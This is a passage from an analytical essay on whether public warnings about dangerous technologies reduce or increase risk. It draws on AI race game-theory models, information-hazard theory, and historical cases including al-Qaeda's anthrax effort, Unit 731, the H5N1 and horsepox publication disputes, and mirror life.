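Playing down the prize makes this race completely safe, but playing down the danger makes it much worse. In the third row, the teams believe that their AI will work with probability 0.2 + 0.8s. The gain from cutting a little safety is now proportional to that whole probability, and the loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4. The two are equal when s is 0.25. The teams cut safety because winning looks more attractive when they expect the AI to work, and because each precaution seems to achieve less.

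The fourth row may be the most realistic, because people who hear that AI is weaker than they thought may also conclude that it is safer. The expert still reduces the risk in this case, but by less than if listeners had not drawn that conclusion. If they underestimated the danger by a third, the benefit would disappear and the risk would return to 50%.

The figures depend on the values chosen. Halving e happens to be just enough to remove the risk, but if the teams thought that e was 0.8, the risk would fall only to 37.5%. If only one team comes to think that winning matters half as much, and the other team anticipates its greater caution, the risk falls only to about 28%, and the persuaded team's chance of winning drops from 50% to about 40%. An expert who can reach only her own government should therefore expect a smaller benefit, and should expect to be accused of helping the other side.

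By the same calculation, exaggerating the danger would also reduce the risk. If the teams thought disaster had a probability of 1.25(1 − s), they would choose a safety level of 0.7 and the risk would fall to 30%. Both kinds of falsehood look better in the model than they are, because nobody in it can discover that the expert misled them.

Emery-Xu and colleagues come closest to modelling claims about danger by letting states differ in how much they care about avoiding a disaster. The race is safer when states care more on average. But a state that cares a lot will still cut corners if it faces one that doesn't, so a warning that persuades only one side loses some of its effect.

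They also warn that hype about rapid and certain progress could add to the risk, because competitors who think the path to AI is clear may overestimate how much they would gain by cutting corners. This gives an expert who really is uncertain about progress some reason to say so. Their example of hype in 2023, the excitement about language models leading to human-level AI soon, looks weaker today.

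Experts may also be able to reduce the perceived value of winning without misleading anyone. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a developer who builds AGI that does what it is told will still face other catastrophic risks, such as misuse and harms that build up gradually. Avoiding these risks would limit how the winner could use the technology. If that is right, some competitors are overestimating the value of winning, and experts can tell them so.

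### Newer models of the prize and the danger

Several models from 2025 and 2026 give more attention to the costs and benefits of winning. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and speeding up at the expense of safety. Both are likely to speed up when the advantage of being first looks larger than the risks. When the risks look larger, they may still speed up, but an agreement to go slowly becomes more stable. The model assumes that both countries see the risks and benefits the same way, so it can't show what happens if only one of them is misled.

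*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes a related weakness in its model, which treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe such as nuclear war. A state would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If the model allowed for this, breaking an agreement could be more tempting when the chance of catastrophe is low. Presumably the same could be true if a state merely believed the chance was low.

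*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* contains a more detailed version of the choice. Two countries decide whether to race to superintelligence, with a 15% chance that the winner loses control of it, or to pause until they can build it safely. The cost of losing control, C, is measured against the benefit of winning safely, which is set at 1. For evenly matched countries in a race where the winner takes everything, and with little doubt about the technology, the paper's formulas give these results:

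- If C is below about 1.6, both countries race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same.
- If C is above about 8.9, each will pause whatever the other does.

Suppose the true cost is 2, so the countries could agree to pause. If experts persuade them that it is only 1.5, they can no longer agree and both race. If experts instead persuade them that the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the lower threshold drops from 1.6 to about 0.8, and an agreement becomes easier to reach. Doubling the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence has a similar effect, lowering the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

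The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its model assumes that both countries know how much harm losing control would cause. The authors recognise that governments act on what they believe, but leave the effects of differing beliefs to future work.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion about warnings. In his model, the race is already under way and two players are deciding whether to deploy AGI before the other does. The AGI is worth V to the winner, costs I to deploy and works safely with probability π. If it fails, both players suffer a loss of D. When the winner takes everything, their payoffs are:

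- For the player who deploys: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- For the player who waits: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a disaster appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect which option is better for a player. Deploying is better whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the disaster would be. For example, if I is 10, π is 80% and D is 200, a player will deploy AGI once V is above 12.5, although deploying has a positive expected value only when V is above 62.5. Doubling D to 400 raises the second threshold to 112.5 but leaves the first unchanged.

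Warnings can even backfire if a player thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it believes its own AGI would have an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's a 75% chance. If D is 100, it will deploy once the AGI is worth 6.25. If D is 200, it will deploy even an AGI worth nothing to it, just to stop the rival from going first. Greater fear of a disaster therefore makes it act sooner. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Altman, Amodei and Musk, and it closely resembles Altman's 2015 argument that someone other than Google should build AI first.

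The model's main weakness is its assumption that if one player waits, its rival will certainly deploy. The harm from a disaster therefore counts equally against deploying and waiting, so it cancels out. Tan acknowledges that Abraham and colleagues describe an earlier stage, when both countries can still choose to hold back. If both can still wait, waiting reduces the chance of a disaster, and the harm no longer cancels out.

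Even on Tan's assumptions, warnings can still help if they make disaster seem more likely. The size of the disaster cancels out, but its probability still matters because a player wins the prize only if the AGI works. If both players thought the AGI had a 40% chance of working instead of 80%, they would wait until it was worth 25 instead of 12.5. So an expert talking to a developer who trusts its own precautions more than anyone else's would do better to challenge that trust than to describe the disaster more vividly.

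## Can warnings lead attackers to a weapon they had overlooked?

The competitors in race models all want to avoid a disaster, even when they risk one. A terrorist group may want to cause one, and a public warning could draw its attention to a weapon it had overlooked. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda, wrote that "the enemy" had drawn his attention to biological weapons by worrying about them so often. His message is good evidence that warnings can have this effect. It is much harder to say how often they do, or whether they inspire more attacks than they prevent.

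### How information can be dangerous without being secret

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, describes several ways in which true information can lead to harm. Four of them matter most for warnings:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without further help, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb.
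- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something that people could already have known. If a government talks mainly about defending itself against viruses, an enemy may decide that viruses are more promising than explosives.
- A signalling hazard comes from what a statement or action reveals about the person behind it. Serious researchers may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, for example, because working on it would make them look like cranks too.

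Drawing attention to public information can create an attention hazard because attackers have limited time. Suppose the world's libraries contain a thousand ideas for causing mass harm, and a group has time to investigate five. If it picks at random, each idea has a 0.5% chance of being chosen. If experts then publicly name the ten that frighten them most, and the group picks from those, the chance for each idea on the list rises to 50%. The group could already have read about all ten, but the experts have done most of the searching for it. Bostrom points out that the better defenders are at finding their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

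How a speaker describes a danger can also matter. Bostrom adds that a vivid description can affect people in ways that a dry account of the same event does not.

Staying silent also has risks. An adversary who notices someone trying to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable, as Flyorov did when papers on fission disappeared from the journals. Bostrom gives the example of Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The ablest researchers may also say too little about a danger for fear of looking foolish, a signalling hazard that can leave the danger unstudied.

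Bostrom does not estimate how common or serious these hazards are, or weigh them against the benefits of information. He writes that "one likes to believe" studying a risk usually reduces it, but doesn't claim to have shown this.

### When does a warning prevent more attacks than it causes?

As an invented example of the trade-off, suppose ten groups are already trying to use a certain weapon, and each has a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.10. A public warning brings in two more groups, but it also reaches the people who defend the targets.

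| What happens | Groups | Chance of success for each | Expected successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives a warning | 10 | 1% | 0.10 |
| Defenders ignore the warning | 12 | 1% | 0.12 |
| Defenders cut each group's chance by 10% | 12 | 0.9% | 0.108 |
| Defenders cut each group's chance by 30% | 12 | 0.7% | 0.084 |

The warning leaves the overall risk unchanged if defenders cut each group's chance of success by about 17%. In general, if *n* groups are already interested and the warning adds another *a* groups, it reduces the risk only if defenders cut the chance of success by more than *a*/(*n* + *a*). The original 1% doesn't appear in this formula. A more dangerous weapon makes the decision matter more, but on these assumptions it doesn't change which choice is better.

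Prior public knowledge does change the break-even point. Suppose one of the two new groups would soon have learned of the weapon anyway, from the news or from ordinary reading. Silence would then leave eleven groups and 0.11 expected attacks. A warning that leads to a 10% cut in expected attacks gives 0.108, which is now slightly better than silence, and the break-even cut falls to about 8%. If both groups would have found out anyway, any improvement in defences makes the warning worthwhile.

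But defenders also read the news, and if they have already done everything a warning would prompt them to do, the warning has no benefit either. An expert should therefore ask which side knows less, because a warning is most useful when attackers know about a weapon and defenders don't, and most dangerous when the reverse is true.

The sum also assumes that the new groups are as capable as the old ones. A group that first hears of a weapon on television may well be less capable. If each new group had only a 0.25% chance of success, defenders would need to cut every group's chances by 5% to offset the added risk. But if the warning attracted a single state with a 10% chance, defenders would need to cut everyone's chances by half.

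Warnings can also make attacks less deadly. If a warning led hospitals to prepare, and this halved the deaths from each attack, the twelve groups would do less harm than the original ten even if each group's chance of success stayed the same.

Finally, the numbers leave out other attacks that a group may be planning if it overlooks the weapon. If a warning leads a group to give up bombs for a weapon it can't make, the group becomes less dangerous.

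### Ishii and the Geneva Protocol

In June 1925, governments signed a protocol in Geneva against the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that the protocol did not stop countries from acquiring or stockpiling them. Ishii Shiro, a Japanese army doctor, is often said to have concluded that biological weapons must be effective because governments had thought them worth banning. He later led Unit 731, which developed biological weapons in occupied China and experimented on prisoners. Specialists widely accept that the unit killed 3,000 people at its main site.

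The story about Ishii's motive is much less well supported than the rest of his history. Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, introduces it with "It is said" and gives no source, although he documents other parts of the programme from Japanese military records. He also doesn't explain Ishii's reasoning. The Protocol might have convinced Ishii that such weapons worked, but he could also have noticed that it allowed armies to prepare them, or assumed that other countries would cheat. Popular histories such as TheCollector's *Unit 731* present as fact the familiar version, in which Ishii deduced that the weapons must be effective because people feared and opposed them so much.

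Ishii had other possible sources for the idea. He spent two years studying research facilities in America and Europe before the army approved his laboratory in 1932, seven years after the Protocol. Japan's occupation of north-eastern China then gave him a place to experiment on people.

The Soviet Union also started a biological weapons programme in the 1920s. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces it to Russian armies' experience of epidemics and of German chemical weapons. Disease had caused more casualties than weapons in Russia's three big wars of the early twentieth century. A military planner who knew that history could have thought of using disease as a weapon without getting the idea from a treaty.

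If Ishii did take the ban as proof that biological weapons worked, he overestimated them. In 1941 he told a superior that spreading disease deliberately was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought". His unit's attack on the city of Ningbo the year before had killed 106 people, and Tsuneishi considers it a military failure given the risks to the bombers. In 1942 Japanese troops entered an area their own side had contaminated. According to a medic American forces later captured, more than 10,000 of them fell ill and at least 1,700 died. The army's general staff lost all confidence in the weapons, but Ishii's unit kept working on them until the end of the war.

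Despite these failures, the programme killed many people in experiments, and Tsuneishi gives no total for Chinese deaths from the attacks. The failures also show how much defenders can gain from information. A month after the attack on Ningbo, Japanese aircraft tried to start an epidemic in Jinhua. People there collected what the aircraft had dropped, a hospital examined it, and no outbreak followed. When Japan attacked Changde the next year, the Chinese applied what they had learned and kept casualties in single figures. But they had learned it from real attacks, and officials might not have acted so quickly on a forecast.

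The Protocol's benefits should also be counted. Zanders credits it with making chemical and biological warfare less legitimate, which laid the foundations for later treaties to eliminate both kinds of weapon. Even if the story about Ishii is true, one man's reaction is poor evidence of how the Protocol affected everyone else.

### Al-Zawahiri's message

The evidence about al-Qaeda is much better because it comes from the group's own files. In late 2001, Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter covering the war in Afghanistan, paid $1,100 for two computers stolen from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul the night before the city fell (ArtsJournal, 2004).

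The files included a message of 15 April 1999 from al-Zawahiri to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes it. Al-Zawahiri wrote that, despite the extreme danger of these weapons, al-Qaeda had noticed them only because "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done so, he explained, by worrying so often that people could make them "simply with easily available materials". He and Atef started a weapons programme the next month.

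This is far stronger evidence than the story about Ishii, because al-Zawahiri wrote the message before the programme began, in private, to another leader, and neither man had an obvious reason to mislead the other. A thief and a seller had handled the computers, but other people later found a laboratory under construction near Kandahar and letters to al-Zawahiri from a microbiologist he had employed. Those discoveries confirm that the programme existed, but al-Zawahiri's word is still the only evidence of where the idea came from.

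Al-Zawahiri did not say which warnings he meant. One candidate is a television appearance by the American defence secretary, William Cohen, in November 1997. Cohen held up a bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half its population. Searchers in Afghanistan allegedly found a photograph of him holding the bag. If they did, somebody in al-Qaeda had probably noticed the appearance, but the photograph wouldn't prove that it prompted the group's interest in biological weapons.

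George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead believed that al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both explanations could be partly right. Al-Qaeda had a committee for such weapons from the early 1990s, and in 1998 bin Laden called acquiring them a "religious duty". The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, adds that al-Zawahiri ran the anthrax project alongside an effort to get nuclear weapons, probably in case that effort failed. So al-Qaeda already wanted to kill on a huge scale, and the warnings more likely affected which weapon it tried. This is still a real effect, and Bostrom describes it when he writes about an adversary searching through many possible ways to do harm.

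Al-Zawahiri seems to have been impressed by the claim that the weapons were easy to make, but that claim may not have been true. Milton Leitenberg, a specialist in biological weapons, argued that officials and others had "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" the threat of bioterrorism for a decade, and Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006) welcomed his report as a corrective. If Leitenberg was right, experts could have made the weapons less attractive to al-Qaeda by describing the difficulties accurately, without understating anything. However, Leitenberg is also a source for the suggestion that Cohen's appearance triggered al-Qaeda's interest, so the same critic of the warnings supplied both parts of this argument.

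Al-Qaeda found the work hard. The programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His replacement had only a bachelor's degree, and the American-led invasion of 2001 forced him to abandon the laboratory. Aum Shinrikyo, which had much more money and technology, also failed with anthrax. The known budget and staffing make it hard to accept the Belfer Center's description of al-Qaeda's project as "sophisticated", although a government commission concluded in 2005 that the group had got further than American intelligence first thought.

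Al-Qaeda's budget for the project was so small that the work can't have taken much away from the group's other plans, including the attacks of September 2001. This weakens the argument that the warnings did some good by sending the group after a weapon it could not make.

### American deception and the Soviet programme

In November 1969 President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme. At about the same time, the Soviet Union decided to expand its own. According to *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000), American intelligence used double agents, including a Soviet general named Dmitri Polyakov, to tell the Soviets falsely that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. Soviet leaders stepped up their own work in January 1973, around the time they received this story, and Garthoff asked whether the deception had backfired.

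The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a long study by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. They call the deception "a horrendous mistake", but claim only that it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that America had never really stopped.

Zilinskas, writing alone in 2016, dates the decision to build the new programme to between 1969 and 1971. Disinformation that arrived around January 1973 would have come too late to cause that decision, although it could have encouraged the Soviets to do more. Leitenberg and Zilinskas date the deception to the late 1960s, which would be early enough to affect the original decision.

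Zilinskas's 2016 study lists six factors behind that decision, and American deception is not one of them. Several concern Soviet institutions. The Soviet Union already had a weapons programme to build on and a civilian industry that could hide a new one. Leading biologists wanted money for genetic engineering and knew the best way to get it was to promise the military new weapons. The armed forces wanted to copy almost any new Western technology.

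Soviet leaders distrusted Nixon's announcement. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons facilities and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet scientists that America was still developing biological weapons, so their country had to do the same. But Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known that America had stopped. If so, the supposed American programme gave them a justification for their own, which they might have used even without Polyakov's help.

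An ordinary publication may also have helped them. In 1970 an American military journal published a doctor's article about weapons that might one day target particular ethnic groups. Zilinskas believes that it reached the general in charge of the Soviet programme. In the Soviet Union such an article would usually have had official approval, so Soviet officers may have assumed that this one did too. This is conjecture, because the Soviet records are still secret, but it suggests how speculation could cause harm abroad even if nobody at home takes it seriously.

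The deception itself is a poor test of whether honest warnings are dangerous, because the United States was making false claims to a rival about its own capabilities, and Bostrom's definition covers only true information. The case is better evidence against lying to rivals about weapons.

The evidence that publishing technical details helped the Soviets is firmer, because investigators can compare weapon designs directly, whereas claims about inspiration depend on motives. In the 1970s the United States declassified many documents from its old programme, and one Soviet weapon closely resembled a design in them. The American government tried to reclassify many of the documents in 2001, after some had been circulating for more than 35 years.

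A parallel deception about nerve gas combined false impressions with real data. According to Penguin Random House's summary of *Cassidy's Run*, a book about the operation, the Americans passed the Soviet Union more than 4,500 pages of classified documents, including formulas for nerve gas. Although a publisher has reason to play up a book's importance, the summary claims only that this "could have spurred" Moscow to make a more powerful gas.

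### The attacks that never happened

Historians can find cases like al-Zawahiri's because an attacker inspired by a warning may leave a memo, a laboratory or victims. An attack that a warning prevents often leaves no evidence. For example, a group may fail because a warning led a warehouse to install better locks, and no one may learn that the group tried.

The earlier example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there were a thousand separate warnings like the one in its last row, each adding two groups to the original ten and leading defenders to cut every group's chance of success by 30%. Without the warnings, there would be about 100 successful attacks. With them, there would be about 84, because better defences would prevent 30 attacks by the original groups, while groups inspired by the warnings would carry out 14. A historian with full access to the attackers' files could trace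 those 14 attacks to warnings but might find no sign of the 30 that were prevented, so the warnings would look harmful even though they had reduced the total.

Records of what inspired attackers are also incomplete. Japanese authorities destroyed many of Unit 731's documents after the surrender, Russia keeps the Soviet archives closed, and al-Zawahiri's message became public only because a reporter needed a computer. Other attackers may have got their ideas from warnings without leaving any evidence. Good stories also spread more easily than dull ones, which may be why people repeat the one about Ishii so confidently. Three well-known cases are enough to show that a warning might inspire an attacker, but not whether warnings do more harm than good.

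### Do attackers need anyone to tell them about AI?

Most people come across AI, unlike anthrax. A criminal who already uses ChatGPT for ordinary writing can easily try it on a fraudulent email. For obvious uses like that, an expert's warning adds little to what the criminal can learn by using the product. A warning is more likely to help attackers if it identifies a use that few people would think to try, because it then saves them the search that Bostrom describes.

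In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used AI agents. The hackers cannot have got the idea from the publicity about Mythos, which came the following spring, but they could have got it from earlier publicity, from using the tools, or from colleagues. Anthropic's disclosure describes how much of the work the group left to AI, but doesn't establish why the group turned to it.

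Anthropic announced Mythos well before the public could use a model like it, which offers one way to separate the effects of publicity and availability. If publicity attracts criminals, attempts to hack with other AI models should have risen soon after the announcement. If availability matters more, the larger rise should have come after the public could use a model like Mythos.

Such figures may rise after the announcement because companies look harder for misuse, even if the number of attempts stays the same. Companies also can't count people who escape detection or run downloaded models on their own computers. Attackers' private messages about their plans, like al-Zawahiri's, would be better evidence of motive, but investigators usually get them only after an arrest or a leak.

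AI could also make past failures less reassuring. Al-Qaeda became interested in anthrax but could not recruit people with the necessary expertise. If an AI model could supply some of that expertise, the groups that a warning attracts would be more likely to succeed. In the earlier calculation, raising the new groups' chance of success from 0.25% to 1% raises the cut defenders must achieve from about 5% to 17%. How much AI can help will vary by field, since a model can explain a procedure more easily than it can give someone laboratory practice.

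A warning about AI can also reach the company that runs the model, which can change the model, refuse certain requests or close an attacker's account. Natural diseases have no equivalent defender. If the company responded by halving every group's chance of success, the number of groups could double from ten to twenty before the expected number of attacks rose above 0.10. The company loses most of that control once attackers have downloaded the model, because they can keep using the old version.

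## How have biologists chosen between warning and silence?

Al-Zawahiri got the idea of biological weapons from people who did not intend to give it to him. In three more recent cases, biologists had to decide what to publish knowing that the wrong people might read it. They argued about a flu virus in 2011, a relative of smallpox in 2018 and, in 2024, a kind of bacterium that nobody can yet make.

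### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

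US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) what the journals should do. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, points out that the board had no legal power over them. In December it unanimously recommended printing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Readers would still learn the main finding, that H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals, which nobody had been sure of before. Board members compared their position to that of nuclear physicists in the 1940s. Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year.

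The board's plan was a form of tiered disclosure, which means giving the general finding to everyone and the sensitive detail only to those who need it. It didn't survive the winter. In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO), 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication, according to *One Study, Two Paths*. Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and in late March the board looked at them again. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out how the two sides disagreed about Fouchier's paper:

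| Issue | Majority (12) | Minority (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse in the near future | Unlikely, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly harmful and able to spread by air | Possible, because the viruses did spread by air and seemed as harmful as the original |
| Help for public health | Knowing the mutations could improve surveillance and vaccine planning | Little help soon, and watching for these mutations might distract from natural ones |
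| International cooperation | Other countries might think America was holding back health information | Important, but the benefits of publishing would probably take time |

*One Study, Two Paths* reports another reason for the reversal, from board member Kenneth Berns. He said the board had "found out they couldn't make redaction work", because no agency was willing to pass the missing details to the people who needed them. The official record fits his account, since both sides called for a secure way to share such results. The board had wanted to publish the finding and share the method with only a few people, but in practice it had to choose between telling everyone and telling nobody. Its vote is therefore weak evidence that full publication was the safest course.

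Michael Osterholm, who voted with the minority on Fouchier's paper, thought the meeting was lopsided. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), published by Osterholm's own research centre, describes his leaked letter. In it, he complained that the technical experts who spoke did the same kind of research as Fouchier and Kawaoka, and that nobody working on the front line against H5N1 came to say whether the details would help. He also called the security briefing one of the most "useless" he had heard, a complaint outsiders can't judge because the briefing is classified. An official at the National Institutes of Health replied that Osterholm had misunderstood some points and had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012).

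Both papers came out in 2012. In the same week as the vote, the US government introduced a policy of checking for such dangers before funding an experiment, when stopping is much easier than after someone has written up the results.

### Horsepox

That policy covered only government-funded research. By the summer of 2016, David Evans and Ryan Noyce, of the University of Alberta in Canada, had built the horsepox virus from made-to-order DNA. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company that hoped to turn the virus into a smallpox vaccine, funded the work. Berger (2024) reports that Evans and Noyce told the WHO it had taken six months and $100,000. Horsepox does not infect people, but its relative smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. Evans and Noyce accept that any method for building horsepox could also be used to build smallpox.

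Evans sat on the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research. That November, he told the committee about horsepox in a late addition to the agenda, when the virus already existed. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer attending his first meeting, called it "a unilateral act" in NPR's *Did pox virus research put potential profits ahead of public safety* (2018). Evans responds that in 2015 he had told another WHO group about a possible contract to make a pox virus.

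Instead of building horsepox, Evans could have used a natural sample, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention held and would have given him for research. He told NPR he had worried that forgotten restrictions on the sample might make a vaccine hard to sell, although his paper had described it as "unavailable for investigation". Even after building the virus, he and Tonix could have withheld the method. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, suggests that they might have reported how well horsepox worked as a vaccine without saying where the virus came from. Readers would probably have assumed that it came from a horse, so this would have avoided spreading the method but come close to deceiving them. Seth Lederman, who runs Tonix, said the company needed a published paper to communicate with investors, and that a patent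 application would have revealed the method anyway.

A couple of journals rejected the horsepox paper. *PLOS One* sent it to a committee, whose members discussed it by email for about two weeks without consulting outside security experts and agreed unanimously to publish. Several people wrote to the journal to object. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, notes that a paper needs only one journal to accept it, however many reject it. If five journals each have a 20% chance of accepting a risky paper and decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

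The committee's main reason was that the horsepox paper used known methods and gave no new information that would specifically enable anyone to make smallpox. Thiel, who had been the paper's academic editor, agrees in *Synthetic viruses* (2018) and traces each step to earlier publications. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) replies that nobody had ever built such a large virus this way, and that the horsepox paper explains how its authors got past several obstacles. Endy said the paper contained things he wouldn't have known how to do. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), Noyce and Evans add that the work still needs advanced training and equipment that few people have.

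Evans's own account to WHO weakens the authors' defence. He said he did the work to show that re-creating a pox virus was more than a theoretical possibility. If people needed that proof, they learned something new from the paper, even if every technique in it was old. Inglesby rejects this reason for doing the work, because anyone could use the same argument to justify creating a danger just to prove that it exists.

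Pandora Report accuses the committee of dramatically understating the risk. Nothing suggests that the committee's members privately thought the risk was higher, but they never published their deliberations, so outsiders could not see how they weighed the risk. Nobody is publicly known to have used the paper to make smallpox. As for the benefits, *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (Koblentz, 2018) found the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case weaker.

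### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and right hand. All known life uses right-handed sugars to build its genes and left-handed amino acids to build its proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. It might have no natural predators, and immune systems might not be able to fight it.

For years the idea of mirror life attracted mainly enthusiasm. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis promoted it in their book *Regenesis* as a kind of biology that would stay safely isolated. In 2019 Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt, the critic of the horsepox paper, to study biosecurity. According to Ornes in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, someone at Open Philanthropy had suggested looking into mirror life.

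Five years later, 38 scientists, including Church, Endy and Esvelt, published a warning in *Science*. Zimmer (2024) reported that they wanted to ban research that could lead to a mirror bacterium, and that a 299-page technical report accompanied the warning. Two of the scientists write in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology they now opposed. The group expected that someone could build a mirror bacterium in 10 to 30 years.

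The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria explain in their technical report why they went public instead of privately briefing a few funders and governments. Making a mirror bacterium within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists, a large budget and free access to specialised supplies. A malicious group would struggle to do that alone. The greater risk was that respectable scientists would develop the necessary parts without realising where they led, and a public warning could stop them while giving an attacker very little to use soon. "Let's not go there," Mark Davis, a co-author, told Stanford University (2024). The report also argues that if those scientists stay away from the work, it can remain too difficult for anyone else.

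Whether to warn about mirror bacteria is a much easier decision than whether to warn about anthrax, because nearly everyone who could build a mirror bacterium might also listen to the warning. This reasoning would fail if the work became easy enough for a small group, because people who learned of the danger from the warning could then build one.

The authors got much of the attention they wanted. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* lists what followed in 2025: a meeting of experts convened by the British government's science office, a mention in a report by UNESCO's bioethics committee, conferences in Paris and Manchester, and the German biological safety commission's endorsement of the recommendations. The paper is also a response, since it concerns a test for detecting mirror organisms. Few people would have had a reason to work on such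 a test if the danger had stayed secret.

In June 2026, Imperiale and Casadevall concluded in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* that the risks of mirror organisms far outweighed the benefits, but that mirror molecules were worth pursuing. Both had served on the board that judged the bird flu papers. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* objected somewhat to the emphasis, noting that much of the discussion had focused on the dangers. Participants at the British meeting acknowledged that many of the risks would remain unknown unless someone made a mirror organism. None of these responses legally prevents anyone from making one, and nobody will know for a decade or more whether the warning worked.

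### When the danger gives away the method

The practical rule biologists can draw from these cases is to announce the class of danger but withhold the method. The board tried to do this with bird flu, while the horsepox team did the opposite. The mirror life group could follow the rule easily because no complete method existed.

The rule works less well once somebody has succeeded, because a person who knows that a virus can be built has less reason to give up after a few failures than a person who is only guessing. Anyone who heard a one-sentence summary of the bird flu or horsepox results knew that it could be done. Withholding the details would have slowed an imitator down, but the imitator would still have known that success was possible.

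An announcement can also connect facts that were already public. Esvelt writes that specialists in synthetic biology already knew large pox viruses could be built, because other researchers had assembled far larger genomes. Most people would not have concluded this from a paper about yeast, but journalists covering horsepox stated it explicitly. This is an attention hazard, and omitting the methods would not have removed it. Esvelt is so wary of such connections that he gives no references for a paragraph about dangerous information already on the internet.

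Defenders sometimes need the same details that would help an attacker. A laboratory can't watch for dangerous flu mutations without knowing which ones to look for, and a company that sells DNA needs to recognise an order for part of a deadly virus. Esvelt proposes letting companies check encrypted fragments of their orders against an encrypted database of hazardous sequences. They would learn that an order was dangerous without seeing the list, and the people running the database would not see their customers' secrets. The software would do some of what the bird flu board had no agency to do.

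### Can AI help someone make a biological weapon?

In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that AI models could already supply some of the hard-to-find knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that they would supply all of it within two or three years. Anthropic had tested its models with biosecurity experts but kept the details private.

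Critics of such claims complain that outsiders can't check withheld evidence. A company may report that its model gave alarmingly good answers, but readers can't tell whether the answers were correct or whether an ordinary search would have turned up the same information.

The evidence that a model is dangerous may itself be dangerous information. Publishing a model's best answers about how to make a pathogen would make them available to anyone, including people with no access to the model. Independent experts could check the answers in confidence instead. This is a good reason to hide the answers, but not to hide how many people took part in a test, what the comparison group could use, or how the judges scored the results. Companies could publish those details without helping an attacker. The mirror life group published 299 pages that critics could examine and dispute, even though its subject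 was also dangerous.

Secrecy can also prevent people from checking reassuring claims. The horsepox committee concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks but did not publish its reasoning, so Inglesby could not check its optimism, just as sceptics of AI cannot check a company's warnings.

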